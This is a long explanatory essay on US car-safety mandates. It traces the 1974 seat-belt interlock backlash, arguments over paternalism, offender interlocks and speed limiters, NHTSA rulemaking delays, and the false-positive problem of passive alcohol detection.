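By 19 October 1973, two months into the requirement, NHTSA had received more than 400 letters about the interlock and estimated that over 98 percent were hostile. Car dealers said it was reducing their sales. In *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos 2020), the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw says Congress got more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre" that October, when President Nixon forced out the prosecutor investigating Watergate.

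Letter writers aren't a fair sample of drivers. In an IIHS survey of people driving 1974 models, at least 29 percent named the interlock among the features they liked least, so many others may not have minded it. But a newspaper check of new owners found it "almost universally disliked", and nobody seems to have found a group that liked it.

On 12 August 1974, during House debate on a bill about vehicle defects and school buses, Louis Wyman, a New Hampshire Republican, proposed an amendment to ban the seat-belt interlock and any belt warning except a light. Members told stories of stranded motorists and spoke about freedom of choice. The amendment passed by 339 votes to 49. Time's *A No to Belts and Bags* attributed the result to the volume and vehemence of the mail. A month later the Senate voted 64 to 21 for a similar motion.

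President Ford signed the final law on 27 October 1974. In the White House's *Statement by the President* (1974), released the next day, he praised the interlock's aim and urged everyone to wear seat belts, but called forcing them to do so "an unacceptable governmental intrusion into the life of the individual."

Besides ending the requirement, the law, as the U.S. Code later set it out, barred any safety standard from requiring an interlock or letting a manufacturer comply by fitting one. Nor could a standard require a buzzer to sound beyond the first eight seconds after the driver turned the key. Congress also gave itself 60 days to disallow any future rule requiring passive restraints. Officials at the Transportation Department told the president that this was "the most favorable compromise that was attainable", according to the White House's *Enrolled Bill S. 355 Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus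 Safety Amendments of 1974* (1974). Later that year Congress ended the extra highway-safety money it had offered to states that made belt use compulsory.

From February 1975, new cars had a seat belt reminder light and a chime that lasted four to eight seconds. When NHTSA tested them on rental cars leaving Phoenix airport, 13.1 percent of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts in cars with the reminder, compared with 12.8 percent in cars without it. The Transportation Research Board found no evidence that anyone had studied how long a reminder should last before eight seconds was chosen.

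Congress loosened the law in July 2012, nearly 38 years after passing it. It removed the limit on buzzers, which made the 2025 rule on long-lasting reminders possible, and allowed manufacturers to comply using an interlock. The amended text, in the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* (2013), still bars NHTSA from requiring one. IIHS has since tested a device that keeps the car out of gear until the occupants buckle up, with 32 Maryland drivers recently ticketed for not wearing a belt. It concluded that the device could raise belt use, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*. All 32 had volunteered, so they were probably more patient with it than the average buyer would be.

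### Whether carmakers stirred up the backlash

If the industry wrote or caused those letters, the interlock would belong with the cases where producers blocked a mandate. Mother Jones' *Ultimate Fix* (1977) made roughly this accusation. In its account, Ford promoted the interlock to stop air bags and then got rid of the interlock too. It also reported that some congressional staff said Ford had written Wyman's amendment.

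There is good evidence that Ford wanted the interlock as a substitute for air bags. In August 1971 the transportation secretary, John Volpe, told the White House that Ford and Chrysler hoped to prove that belts with interlocks saved as many lives as passive restraints, after which "the requirement for airbags would fully disappear." Ford didn't invent the idea. Seat-belt makers had proposed an interlock at a public meeting in June 1970, and Peugeot and Renault also raised it with NHTSA that year. IIHS found no direct evidence that the White House had suggested the interlock, and thought it most likely emerged during negotiations as a way to delay the air bag rule.

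The claim that Ford wrote the amendment rests on staff whom Mother Jones didn't name. Before the interlock requirement took effect, General Motors, Chrysler, American Motors and Fiat petitioned NHTSA to drop it because they expected the device to be unreliable and to annoy customers. NHTSA dismissed these concerns as speculative, but they turned out to be right.

Most of the evidence of an organised campaign also dates from after the House vote. At the start of September 1974 the heads of General Motors and Ford publicly called for an end to the interlock. That month *Ed Bobit's Publisher's Page* (Bobit, 1974) told 15,000 managers of company car fleets to write to their senators, and Automotive Fleet's *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?* (1974) asked newspapers and broadcasters to get their audiences to do the same. None of this can have produced the letters of October 1973. The disconnected interlocks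 are stronger evidence that owners' dislike was real, since no lobbyist could have persuaded millions of them that a device in their own car was annoying if it wasn't.

But the industry did use the anger. Wyman's amendment would also have stopped NHTSA from requiring air bags, which Wyman justified by citing the carmakers' estimate that they would cost $200 to $300 a car. Time thought that few members had noticed this provision. Allstate, IIHS and several safety groups then lobbied hard to save the air bag rule, and partly succeeded. Hardly anyone lobbied for the interlock. John Moss, the amendment's main opponent in the House debate, didn't try very hard to save the interlock either, and told members that it was the product of Henry Ford II's meeting with Nixon.

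Drivers' opposition ended the interlock requirement and also helped carmakers get a further delay in air bags, since NHTSA cited the interlock debate as a reason for putting off its decision on passive restraints. In a 2000 case about air bags, the U.S. Supreme Court still described public resistance to the interlock as an influence on the rules that followed.

### The argument for refusing

Schlafly had just bought a 1974 car. The law prevented the dealer from disabling the interlock, so her teenage sons disabled it after two weeks of annoyance. She thought the dashboard light was harmless and probably helpful. She called the buzzer "obnoxious", and she objected outright to a government that stopped her from starting her own car. She also complained that buyers had to pay $100 for something they didn't want and wouldn't use.

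Her main argument was that people who don't wear seat belts endanger only themselves. A ban on alcohol would save lives too, she wrote, and drunk drivers kill innocent people in other cars. She thought that in a free society, people who want expensive safety devices should be able to buy them and everyone else should be free to take their chances.

John Stuart Mill had given this argument its classic form in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to others, and that the person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant." Philosophers call this the harm principle, and they call overriding people's choices for their own benefit paternalism.

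One of Mill's examples fits the interlock closely. If a man is about to step onto a bridge that is certain to collapse, and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may drag him back, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, Mill thought the bystander should warn the man and let him decide. Driving without a belt is only risky, since nearly every trip ends safely. On Mill's reasoning, the government could require a reminder but not an interlock.

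People who object to paternalism usually have practical reasons as well. One is that individuals know things about their own situation that an engineer in Washington doesn't, such as the shape of their driveway. Another is the worry that one restriction will lead to others. When Michigan debated a seat-belt law in the early 1980s, one legislator predicted that the government would outlaw smoking next.

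One main reply is that many people who didn't wear belts weren't weighing a risk at all. Some forgot, and in the 1978 survey many thought that belts were dangerous, so they resembled the man who doesn't know about the bridge. The other is that they also endangered other people. An unbelted passenger can be thrown against others in the car, and insurers and taxpayers help pay for the injuries. Mill's defenders can answer that nearly everything a person does burdens somebody else, so a principle with such a wide exception would protect very little.

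The history of seat-belt laws suggests that paternalism wasn't the whole problem. These laws fine adults for failing to protect themselves, and people hated them at first. David Hollister, who sponsored the Michigan bill, received mail comparing him to Hitler. At least eight states rejected such laws on ideological grounds. Yet in New York, the first state to pass one, belt use reached 70 percent in less than a year, and by 2020 it was above 90 percent nationally. A driver who forgets the belt usually isn't fined, and nobody is stranded in a parking lot. Americans accepted laws that police enforced occasionally far more readily than devices that enforced belt use every time they drove.

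### Devices that protect other people

People have generally resisted limits on speeding and drunk driving, which kill people who never agreed to the risk, so they don't object only to being restrained for their own good. Cincinnati's speed governor was meant to protect pedestrians, especially children, but voters rejected it by more than six to one. The European Union had to let drivers switch off its speed warnings. In the United States, Congress ordered a standard for alcohol detection in 2021, and opponents have attacked it ever since as a "kill switch."

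Schlafly's distinction therefore describes how people justify their resistance better than it predicts when they will resist. It is also less clear than it looks, because roughly three in five of the people who die in US drunk-driving crashes are the drunk drivers themselves.

Resistance to a device seems to depend more on how often it gets in the way of people who are doing nothing dangerous, or don't think they are. Most drivers exceed speed limits, and nearly all of them arrive without hitting anyone. They can sincerely believe that speeding kills thousands of people a year without thinking that their own speeding is dangerous. A governor on every car would hold all of them back on every trip to prevent crashes that only a few would have had. Automatic emergency braking also protects people outside the car, and it takes control from the driver more abruptly than a governor does. But it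 acts only for a second or so when a collision is close, and its mandate has met opposition from carmakers rather than drivers.

### Restraint for people with a conviction

Mill thought that drunkenness in itself was no business of the law, but he made an exception for anyone a court had once convicted of violence while drunk. He considered it legitimate to put that person under a special restriction "personal to himself." Lawmakers have since made the same exception, probably without knowing that Mill had.

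An alcohol interlock requires a convicted drunk driver to blow into a tube before the car will start, and again at intervals on the road. Every US state now has an interlock law, and more than half require the device after a first conviction. Researchers have generally found that offenders with an interlock are around two-thirds less likely to be arrested again for drunk driving than similar offenders without one. Most of that advantage disappears once the device is removed, so it seems to restrain people without changing their habits much. Many eligible offenders never install one, because they stop driving, drive illegally or say they have no car.

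Several states are now extending the idea to speed. Washington, D.C., passed a law in 2024 and started its programme in 2025. Since 1 July 2026, judges in Virginia have been able to order a speed limiter instead of a licence suspension for people convicted of extreme speeding, including driving at over 100 mph (Carscoops, *Caught Doing 100 MPH In Virginia?*). The device is an active form of intelligent speed assistance that uses GPS and a map of speed limits. It can't apply the brakes or stop the engine.

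Hurd (2026) reported in *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* that about 100 Virginia drivers had speed limiters by November. They must install one in every car they have permission to drive, and can go to jail for tampering with it. An override for merging or emergencies allows an extra 5 mph for 30 seconds, twice each time they start the car. The main fault so far is that GPS sometimes places the car on the wrong road, so a driver on a 65 mph highway can be held to the 35 mph limit of the street alongside.

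That error is more dangerous than any caused by a bag of groceries in 1974, yet there has been no comparable revolt. One reason is that offenders tend to choose the limiter when the alternative is a licence that only lets them drive to work. Another is that there are few of them. If the device made one mistake in 10,000 trips, a hundred drivers taking four trips a day each would see one mistake between them about every 25 days. People with reckless driving convictions would also get little sympathy if they complained to Congress.

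The policy is spreading quickly. In June 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires a limiter after two offences in a year (Miletich, *Pritzker signs plan requiring speed control devices for reckless drivers*). Georgia, Maryland, New Mexico and Washington State are working on their own programmes, though Washington's doesn't begin until 2029, and ten other states introduced bills in 2026. Nobody yet knows how many crashes the limiters prevent, because D.C. hasn't published results and Virginia has only a few months of experience.

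Interlocks for convicted drunk drivers also can't replace a general mandate, however well they work. Fewer than one in ten of the drunk drivers involved in fatal US crashes have a recent conviction for drunk driving. The rest would not have had an interlock, because no court had reason to order one before the crash.

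## The view that rulemaking itself stalls

Some safety devices go unmandated for years although few people object to them. A warning for unbelted rear passengers costs about $20 a car, and most drivers already tolerate long chimes for the front seats. Yet the US requirement for rear warnings will have taken 21 years from petition to compliance. Scholars of regulation often blame such delays on the rulemaking procedure itself. An agency has to deal with comments, petitions and lawsuits, and also convince the White House budget office that a rule is worth its cost. A proposal can run out of time at any of these points, even without a powerful opponent.

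### From standards to recalls

The classic version of this explanation is *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), by the lawyers Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst. They argued that NHTSA had largely given up its main job, writing safety standards, and turned to ordering recalls. They attributed the shift to "legal culture" rather than pressure from carmakers, and used the term to mean the shared view of courts, Congress and presidents about what an agency may properly do.

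The 1966 Safety Act let NHTSA set standards for all new cars and order recalls, which make manufacturers repair defects in cars they have already sold. Congress expected little from recalls, because defects cause few crashes.

Courts made NHTSA's standards hard to defend. *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (Mashaw and Harfst, 2017) reports that NHTSA lost six of the ten court cases over its rules between 1968 and 1978, including those on passive restraints and antilock brakes for trucks. Companies could sue as soon as NHTSA issued a standard, before anyone had tried to meet it. Judges wanted evidence that the technology worked on real roads, but few vehicles had it, which was why NHTSA was requiring it. An agency in that position can be fairly sure of winning only if it requires what manufacturers already make.

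Recalls were much easier than rulemaking. NHTSA had to show only that a safety-related part had failed in more than a trivial number of cars. It didn't have to explain the failures or prove that anyone had been hurt, and it could win even if owners had overloaded their cars, as long as that misuse was foreseeable. Recalls also weren't subject to the cost-benefit reviews that presidents began to impose on rules in the 1970s. Manufacturers recalled about 15 million vehicles in 1966–1970 and over 39 million in 1976–1980.

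Recalls are a poor substitute for standards because defects cause few crashes, while standards can require equipment such as seat belts, which help in a crash whatever caused it. In a NHTSA survey of 5,471 crashes, published in 2008, investigators traced only 130 to the condition of the vehicle, and some of those involved worn tyres or neglected brakes rather than defects.

The defeats also changed who ran the agency. By 1978 lawyers and policy analysts had more power than the engineers, and NHTSA had moved the head of its rulemaking office, who believed in forcing new technology, to a research site in East Liberty, Ohio. A political scientist who interviewed the staff about a decade later found that they still cared more about avoiding another embarrassment than about issuing rules.

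The legal scholar Cary Coglianese told a Senate subcommittee in 2013 that this account was widely accepted but wrong. He said NHTSA had kept issuing many rules after its losses, and that those losses hadn't caused recalls to rise. But he accepted that output fell for a time, from an average of 49 final rule documents a year in 1967–1976 to 19 a year in the following decade.

Mashaw and Harfst replied that a count of documents doesn't show how little most of the later rules did. NHTSA credited its standards with saving about 23,000 lives in 2002, and seven standards that originated in the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5 percent of them. This is good evidence that the later rules mattered less, but weaker evidence that courts were the reason. Seat belts save more lives than almost any other device, so the early standards, which covered them, were likely to look best whatever the courts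 did.

Carmakers also did some of the stalling. A safety campaigner told Congress that an industry executive had once said companies fought even minor proposals to keep the agency too busy to reach the big ones. From 1981 to 1995 John Dingell, whose district included Ford's headquarters, chaired the House committee that oversaw NHTSA, and he blocked nearly every bill that would have forced it to write rules. Slow procedure made such tactics easier, since an opponent of a rule only had to add to the delay.

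### Whether rulemaking has hardened everywhere

Thomas McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that rulemaking stalls at federal agencies in general. Scholars call the problem ossification, after the hardening of tissue into bone. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 required an agency only to publish a proposal, take comments and briefly state its reasons. Courts, Congress and presidents later added more procedures, analyses and reviews, and McGarity saw agencies starting to look for ways around rulemaking that gave the public less say. That is a loss because, as McGarity later told the Senate, the basic procedure lets people affected by a rule submit evidence and challenge the result in court.

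The rule on tyre-pressure warnings shows how the added reviews can conflict. Congress ordered it in 2000, after a scandal over failing Firestone tyres. NHTSA wanted to require sensors in every tyre, but the White House budget office preferred to allow a cheaper system that would catch only about half of the underinflated tyres. The agency compromised by allowing both for a few years. Safety groups and tyre companies challenged the cheaper option in court, and in 2003 the court struck it out. NHTSA took almost two more years to reissue the rule without it.

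Others doubt that ossification is a general problem. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee pointed out in 2012 that leading scholars had accepted the idea without seriously testing it. After examining the volume and speed of federal rulemaking from 1950 to 1990, they too doubted that the problem was general.

Parrillo (2025), in *Administrative Law as a Choice of Business Strategy*, searched court dockets and earlier studies and found that carmakers didn't challenge a single NHTSA safety standard between 1984 and January 2025. Parrillo agrees with Mashaw and Harfst that carmakers didn't sue because NHTSA had stopped asking for much. Since about 2000, the agency has mostly waited until carmakers were fitting a device to many of their cars and then required it on the rest. A former senior official told Parrillo that companies have little reason to sue over a rule they already more or less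 meet. The absence of lawsuits therefore adds less to the case against blaming them for delay than it first seems to.

Automatic emergency braking suggests that agencies still finish rules when their leaders want to, since NHTSA issued that demanding rule about three years after Congress ordered it. But carmakers sued, as Mashaw and Harfst's account would predict for a rule that requires more than the industry already does. Parrillo gives another reason for the suit. Carmakers have less to gain from protecting people who aren't their customers, and pedestrians account for 66 percent of the lives the rule should save.

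### The seat-belt reminder, from 2007 to 2028

Public Citizen and Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA for rear-seat warnings in 2007. The agency still hadn't proposed a rule in July 2012, when Congress lifted the 1974 limit on buzzers and, in the same act, ordered NHTSA to start work on a rear-seat warning rule. Congress wanted the rule finished in about three years, though NHTSA could decline if it concluded that no rule would meet the Safety Act's tests.

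NHTSA published its proposal in September 2023, eleven years after the act, by far the longest wait. Carmakers may have opposed a rule in private during those years, but the requests for more time that NHTSA describes came after the proposal. Carmakers also had less reason than usual to oppose a rule, since about 97 percent of 2022 models already had a warning for the front passenger and 47 percent had one for the rear seats.

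Some of the work was harder than it sounds. To make the test objective, NHTSA had to define an occupied seat. A child's booster seat, a bag of shopping and a sleeping six-year-old all press on a cushion, so the agency had to decide which of them counts. NHTSA did not require rear-seat sensors, but any that manufacturers use must detect a child as small as a six-year-old, whereas the equivalent international standard requires them to detect only a small adult woman. Removable seats raised another problem, because the car has to detect whether someone has plugged the seat back in. These difficulties don't explain why the rule took eleven years. The agency did other work in that time, and the presidency changed hands twice.

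NHTSA took another sixteen months to resolve the comments on its proposal. Carmakers wanted a two-year phase-in that would start three years after the final rule. The two groups that had filed the petition answered that one year was enough for the rear seats and that waiting would lead to more deaths. NHTSA also softened the front-seat warning. It had proposed a chime that sounded until the occupant buckled up. The final version sounds for at least 30 seconds when the car starts, and then continuously whenever the car is moving at more than about 6 mph with the belt undone.

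NHTSA issued the final rule on 3 January 2025, 17 days before a new president took office, with these estimates.

| | Rear seats | Front seats |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved per year | 26 to 39 | 22 |
| Injuries prevented per year | 148 to 221 | 395 |
| Cost for each car that lacks the device | $19.59 | $2.13 |
| Total cost per year | $166 million | $1.4 million |

Two decades earlier, the Transportation Research Board had expected long-lasting reminders to save at least 1,250 lives a year. The estimate for the front seats is now 22, largely because carmakers had by then fitted long chimes without being required to and more people were wearing belts. The delay made the rule cheaper and easier to accept, but also much less useful.

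The carmakers' trade association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, then petitioned for one more year to comply for both the front and the rear seats, and Volkswagen supported it. The association said that manufacturers usually need 24 to 36 months to check new software on a single model, and that the rule gave them 15 months to check it on every model. Some cars also needed a new instrument panel. The complaint is plausible, but these companies had known since 2012 that a rule for rear seats was likely.

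NHTSA answered in April 2026, fourteen months after the deadline for petitions and five months before the front-seat requirement was due to start. It gave carmakers until September 2028 to meet both requirements, a year longer for the front seats than the association's main request. NHTSA reasoned partly that manufacturers had already settled their plans for 2027 and 2028 models, so changing them would be very expensive or impossible, a problem its own delay in answering had helped to create.

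NHTSA said it couldn't quantify the effect of the extension, but its earlier estimates give a rough upper limit. If no affected car met the standard early, two years without the front-seat rule and one without the rear-seat rule would eventually lead to 70 to 83 more deaths. Many of those cars will meet it early. The change was only an interim rule. NHTSA took comments until 21 May 2026 and promised another final version.

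Of the 21 years, about five passed before Congress acted, another eleven before the proposed rule, and over a year before the final rule. Carmakers' petitions added two years for the front seats and one for the rear. On the public record, lobbying therefore explains at most about a tenth of the delay.

### Deadlines that agencies miss

Congress tried to speed up NHTSA by passing eight laws between 1991 and 2012 that ordered it to work on particular rules, most of them with deadlines. But Congress left unchanged the legal tests that a standard must pass. NHTSA asked Congress not to impose some of these deadlines, partly because it needed time to develop test dummies that would satisfy a court. The agency pays no fine for missing a deadline, and the main penalty is that somebody may sue and a judge may then order it to hurry.

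Rulemaking on backup cameras stalled. A Long Island father who had accidentally reversed over his son campaigned for a rule, and Congress passed a law in 2007 requiring one by 2011. NHTSA postponed it five times. Consumer groups sued, and the agency announced the final rule in March 2014, the day before the court was due to hear the case.

That delay can be explained without carmakers' resistance. The law required NHTSA to issue the rule, but the agency estimated that the cameras would cost $15.9 million to $26.3 million per life saved, when it valued preventing a death at $6.1 million. Waiting eased this conflict. The share of vehicles that came with a camera or offered one rose from about 5 percent in 2005 to 85 percent in 2014, so the rule added little to what buyers were already paying.

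Deadlines also use up staff time. The same 2007 law made NHTSA consider requiring power windows that reverse when they hit something. The agency searched death certificates and emergency-room records and estimated six deaths a year, nearly all of a kind that its two earlier rules on window switches had addressed. It proposed to require what carmakers were already doing, which would have had no cost and no benefit. After complaints from Congress, it dropped the proposal in 2011.

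In 2024, NHTSA had yet to complete 19 rules that Congress had ordered. These probably include both valuable rules that stalled and rules the agency had reason to avoid, and a count of missed deadlines doesn't show how many there are of each.

### Truck speed limiters, from 2006 to 2025

Heavy trucks were a promising case for requiring speed governors. Recent models all have an engine computer that can cap their speed, so a mandate would mostly have meant turning on a feature they already had. A large part of the industry also asked for one. In 2006 the American Trucking Associations, the main lobby for trucking companies, petitioned for a requirement, as did a group led by the large carrier Schneider National.

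The opposition came from smaller operators, led by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association. Many truckers are paid by the mile. US law lets them drive for 11 hours a day, enough in theory for 825 miles at 75 mph but only 715 at 65 mph. A 65 mph mandate would take away faster operators' advantage over companies whose trucks already kept to that speed, without affecting those companies' own operations. Opponents also argued that slow trucks among fast cars would cause crashes, and even large companies such as United Parcel Service shared that worry.

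NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, took ten years to publish a proposal. It appeared in September 2016 and would have capped new trucks over 26,000 pounds at 60, 65 or 68 mph. The agencies expected a 65 mph cap to save 63 to 214 lives a year, worth $716 million to $2.4 billion, along with $848 million in fuel and emissions. The yearly cost ranged from $209 million to $1.56 billion, depending on the speed chosen. But the agencies had estimated only how much less severe crashes would be, and couldn't say whether there would be more or fewer of them.

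A new president took office four months later, and the next formal step came in May 2022, under his successor. FMCSA announced that it would draft a new proposal, this time requiring trucking companies to use the limiters already in their trucks. It received 15,638 comments, about 300 in support and more than 15,000 opposed, and never published the draft.

In July 2025 both agencies gave up. They set out their reasons in FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025). Apart from the missing estimate of crashes, the main ones were these:

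- Automatic braking might prevent many of the same crashes.
- Slower trucks might hold up other traffic, delay farm goods and put more trucks on the road, and the agencies couldn't measure these effects.
- Small operators might lose money.
- All three speeds were below the limits that many states allow trucks on some highways, so the rule would have weakened the states' control of their own roads.
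- The rule might conflict with the 1995 law that abolished the national speed limit, as the owner-operators' association had argued.

Some of these reasons are strong. If cars run into the back of slower trucks, a limiter could cause deaths as well as prevent them, and nobody had measured how many. But the agencies had known about that gap since 2016. They said the comments hadn't filled it, although they could have commissioned research themselves. Automatic braking is an even weaker reason to abandon the limiter rule, because the rule requiring it on heavy trucks was also late. Congress had ordered that rule in 2021, and NHTSA and FMCSA had proposed it in 2023 but not finished it.

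The timing of the withdrawal fits the change of president better than any new finding about trucks. In February 2025 President Trump had ordered agencies to look for regulations to cancel, and the withdrawal counted as a deregulatory action. Lobbying played a part too, since the agencies adopted the owner-operators' legal argument. But the simplest version of the producer explanation predicts that big companies get their way, and many of them had wanted this rule for 19 years.

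A new administration can easily drop an unfinished rule, because the protection that the *State Farm* decision gave to final standards doesn't cover proposals. Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA under President Carter, started many rules, and Mashaw and Harfst describe how easily her successors under President Reagan could discard the ones she hadn't finished. Her successors also found it simple to avoid starting new rules, since courts rarely interfere when an agency does nothing. One administrator kept sending back a proposal for child-seat hooks that would have cost a dollar a car, asking for a hook that cost 97 cents.

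A rule that takes longer than a four-year term therefore needs support from more than one administration, or very good timing, which the seat-belt reminder rule had. If it had been issued three weeks later, the new administration would have inherited a proposal, as it did with the truck speed limiter.

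## The view that many devices were not ready or not worth requiring

A delay in requiring a safety device does harm only if the requirement would have been worthwhile. Some devices would have failed too often in ordinary use, and others would have cost too much for the few deaths they prevented. An agency that holds off on requiring such devices is doing its job, though to outsiders it looks much like one that has stalled.

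A mandate also raises the standard a device has to meet. People who pay extra for an optional device have decided they can live with its faults, whereas a mandate gives the device to everyone, including people who will never need it. If a fault strands one owner in 10,000 each year, it will strand 50 people when half a million choose the device as an option, and 30,000 when all 300 million US vehicles must have it, most of whom never asked for it. The 1974 interlock went wrong in roughly this way. Passive alcohol detection runs a greater risk, because it would test every driver on every trip, and nearly all of them are sober.

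### What Congress ordered in 2021

In 2008 NHTSA and a non-profit group backed by carmakers started a research programme called the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety (DADSS). It has worked on two sensors, one that measures alcohol in the driver's breath and one that measures it through the skin of a fingertip.

In January 2019, a driver with a blood alcohol level nearly four times the legal limit killed five members of a Michigan family, the Abbases, in Lexington, Kentucky. Rana Abbas Taylor, who lost her sister's whole family in the crash, began campaigning for technology that detects drunk drivers. Congress named a bill, usually called the HALT Act, after the family and passed it as part of the infrastructure law of November 2021.

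The law required the government to mandate technology in new passenger vehicles that detects impaired drivers and prevents or limits the car's operation. The technology had to "passively and accurately" detect a driver at or above the legal limit (0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood in nearly every state), passively monitor how someone drives and identify impairment from that, or do both. Congress didn't say how accurate the device had to be. It set a deadline of 15 November 2024 and allowed up to three more years if no standard could pass the Safety Act's tests. In that case NHTSA had to report its reasons and an expected timeline every year.

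Much of the difficulty comes from the word "passively," which NHTSA takes to mean that the occupants don't have to do anything. The interlocks that courts order for convicted drunk drivers work, but the driver has to blow into a tube. The DADSS sensors in several states' test vehicles also need the driver to direct a breath at them. IIHS (2024) objected in comments to the agency that its reading might even rule out the fingertip sensor, since a driver in cold weather may have to take off a glove. IIHS suggested counting as passive any action that drivers would accept as part of starting a trip.

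The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, recommended requiring passive alcohol detection in vehicles in September 2022, according to AutoConnectedCar's *NTSB Advises Vehicle Passive-Integrated Alcohol Detection* (2022). NHTSA published an advance notice in January 2024 and received more than 18,000 comments. The deadline passed in November 2024 without a proposed rule.

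A month later NHTSA reported to Congress that its published review of 331 detection technologies had found no commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment in a driver. The DADSS programme expected to have a breath sensor ready to license by the end of 2025, and fitting it into cars would take another 18 to 24 months. Representative Debbie Dingell and Senator Ben Ray Luján complained in a letter that the report lacked the timeline the law required (Debbie Dingell's office, 2025).

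NHTSA's next report, in February 2026, also had no timeline, and it no longer gave a date for the breath sensor. NHTSA wrote that its findings had not changed materially, that the sensors weren't ready for cars sold to the public, and that it knew of no technology whose makers claimed anything close to 99.9 percent accuracy.

### How many sober drivers a sensor would stop

NHTSA's figures show why even 99.9 percent accuracy might not be enough. Americans make about 227 billion driving trips a year, about 127 million of them while impaired by alcohol. A device that was right 99.9 percent of the time about both sober and impaired drivers would wrongly stop one in a thousand sober trips, or about 227 million a year. It would also stop nearly all of the 127 million impaired trips. Nearly two in three of the 354 million stops would involve sober drivers, because sober trips outnumber impaired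 ones by almost 1,800 to one.

The result depends heavily on the accuracy.

| Accuracy for sober and impaired drivers | Sober trips stopped per year | Impaired trips stopped per year | Share of stops that hit a sober driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.3 billion | 126 million | 95% |
| 99.9% | 227 million | 127 million | 64% |
| 99.99% | 23 million | 127 million | 15% |
| 99.999% | 2.3 million | 127 million | 2% |

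At 99.9 percent accuracy, the average driver would face about one wrongful stop a year. NHTSA wrote that this accuracy could lead to "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both false positives and false negatives. It didn't show its working, and a simple calculation gives several times more. The agency may have been considering the early years of a mandate. If one vehicle in twenty had the device, the devices would wrongly stop about 11 million trips a year.

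In December 2023, NHTSA's acting head, Ann Carlson, said there were close to a billion trips a day, so a device that was 99.9 percent accurate could produce a million false positives. She added that some of those drivers might be on their way to a hospital (Autoblog, 2023).

The carmakers made the same objection. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024) told NHTSA that sensors fast and accurate enough to stop a car before a trip "do not currently exist." It also warned that drivers who never drink would have little patience with a device that occasionally misjudged them. In a passage quoted by Carrier Management, it argued that even one false positive in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers each day. Based on NHTSA's trip figures, the number would be about 62,000.

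Steven Bradbury, the Transportation Department's top lawyer in the first Trump administration, went further in *Comments for the Record* (Bradbury, 2024), which he wrote in a personal capacity as a fellow of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. He considered even 99.99 percent accuracy unacceptable, because a wrongly disabled car could leave someone stranded at night or in heavy traffic. He added that the device would raise the price of new cars and so keep poorer families in older, less safe ones.

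The calculation has weak points, and most of them favour the device. One is the number of impaired trips, which comes from a different source and year than the total and is probably too low, since few people readily admit to driving drunk. NHTSA's figures imply that 0.06 percent of trips are impaired, while IIHS cited roadside surveys that found 0.4 percent of drivers over the limit in Virginia Beach and 1.5 percent nationally on weekend nights. Daytime rates are surely lower than weekend-night ones, so the true rate is probably somewhere between the NHTSA and survey figures. If 0.4 percent of all trips were impaired, a device with 99.9 percent accuracy would be wrong in one stop out of five. A higher rate of drunk driving would make a larger share of the stops correct, but the device would still wrongly stop about 227 million trips.

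A more serious weakness is that a sensor's accuracy varies with how much the driver has drunk, and most of its mistakes involve people close to the limit. If a sensor's readings are typically off by 0.01, random error would almost never give a driver who has drunk nothing a reading of 0.08 or higher. A driver at 0.06 would get such a reading about 2 percent of the time, and a driver at 0.07 about 16 percent of the time. Many of the people wrongly stopped would therefore have been drinking, but within the legal limit.

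Regulators could avoid most of those stops by setting the device to act only at a higher blood alcohol level. IIHS estimated that stopping every driver at 0.08 or more would save 10,158 lives a year. Stopping only those above 0.10 would save 9,243, and stopping only those above 0.15 would save 7,020, about 70 percent of the benefit at 0.08. A sensor set to 0.15 could badly misread a driver at 0.07 and still let the car start. NHTSA has considered beginning at 0.15.

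That leaves errors with other causes, such as a broken sensor, a drunk passenger's breath or mouthwash. IIHS noted that mouthwash can push breath alcohol over the limit, though the effect fades within about 15 minutes. A second check would help with some of these errors, and the carmakers mentioned one that used a different kind of sensor. If two checks each had a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand and their errors were unrelated, only one sober trip in a million would fail both, or about 227,000 a year. But the errors would often be related, since someone who has just used mouthwash will fail a second breath test too.

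A device with many false alarms could still pass a cost-benefit test. At NHTSA's value of $14.1 million per death prevented, saving 10,158 lives a year is worth about $143 billion, or about $630 for each of 227 million wrongful stops. In most of those stops, a sober driver would lose some time or pay for a taxi, so the device could pass even at 99.9 percent accuracy. This assumes that every car has the device and that no drunk driver defeats it. If half of drunk drivers defeated it, the break-even figure would drop to about $315 per stop.

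Even if a device passed that test, the agency would also have to consider whether the public would accept it. The public would probably reject a device that stopped the average driver once a year, as it rejected the 1974 interlock.

### The "kill switch" label

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, wrote that the "kill switch" would let the government control cars. Representative Thomas Massie of Kentucky objected that the dashboard would act as judge, jury and executioner. He described a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car then decides that she is impaired and shuts down.

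Massie's example applies to systems that judge how someone drives, not to a sensor that checks the driver's breath before the car moves. NHTSA also warned that stopping a car in a traffic lane could have serious unintended consequences. IIHS cited research finding that drivers hit disabled vehicles, or people who had got out of them, in nearly 70,000 crashes a year, which kill 505 people annually. It therefore recommended checking drivers only before the trip. If a driver failed, the engine would still start, so nobody would lose heat in winter, but the car wouldn't shift into gear.

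The more literal reading of "kill switch" is wrong because the law doesn't authorise remote shutdown, tracking or police access to driving data. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the main group campaigning for the law, pointed this out (MADD, 2026). The alcohol industry, which makes the dangerous product, also wanted the mandate, and the president of the Distilled Spirits Council called the kill-switch claims a scare tactic.

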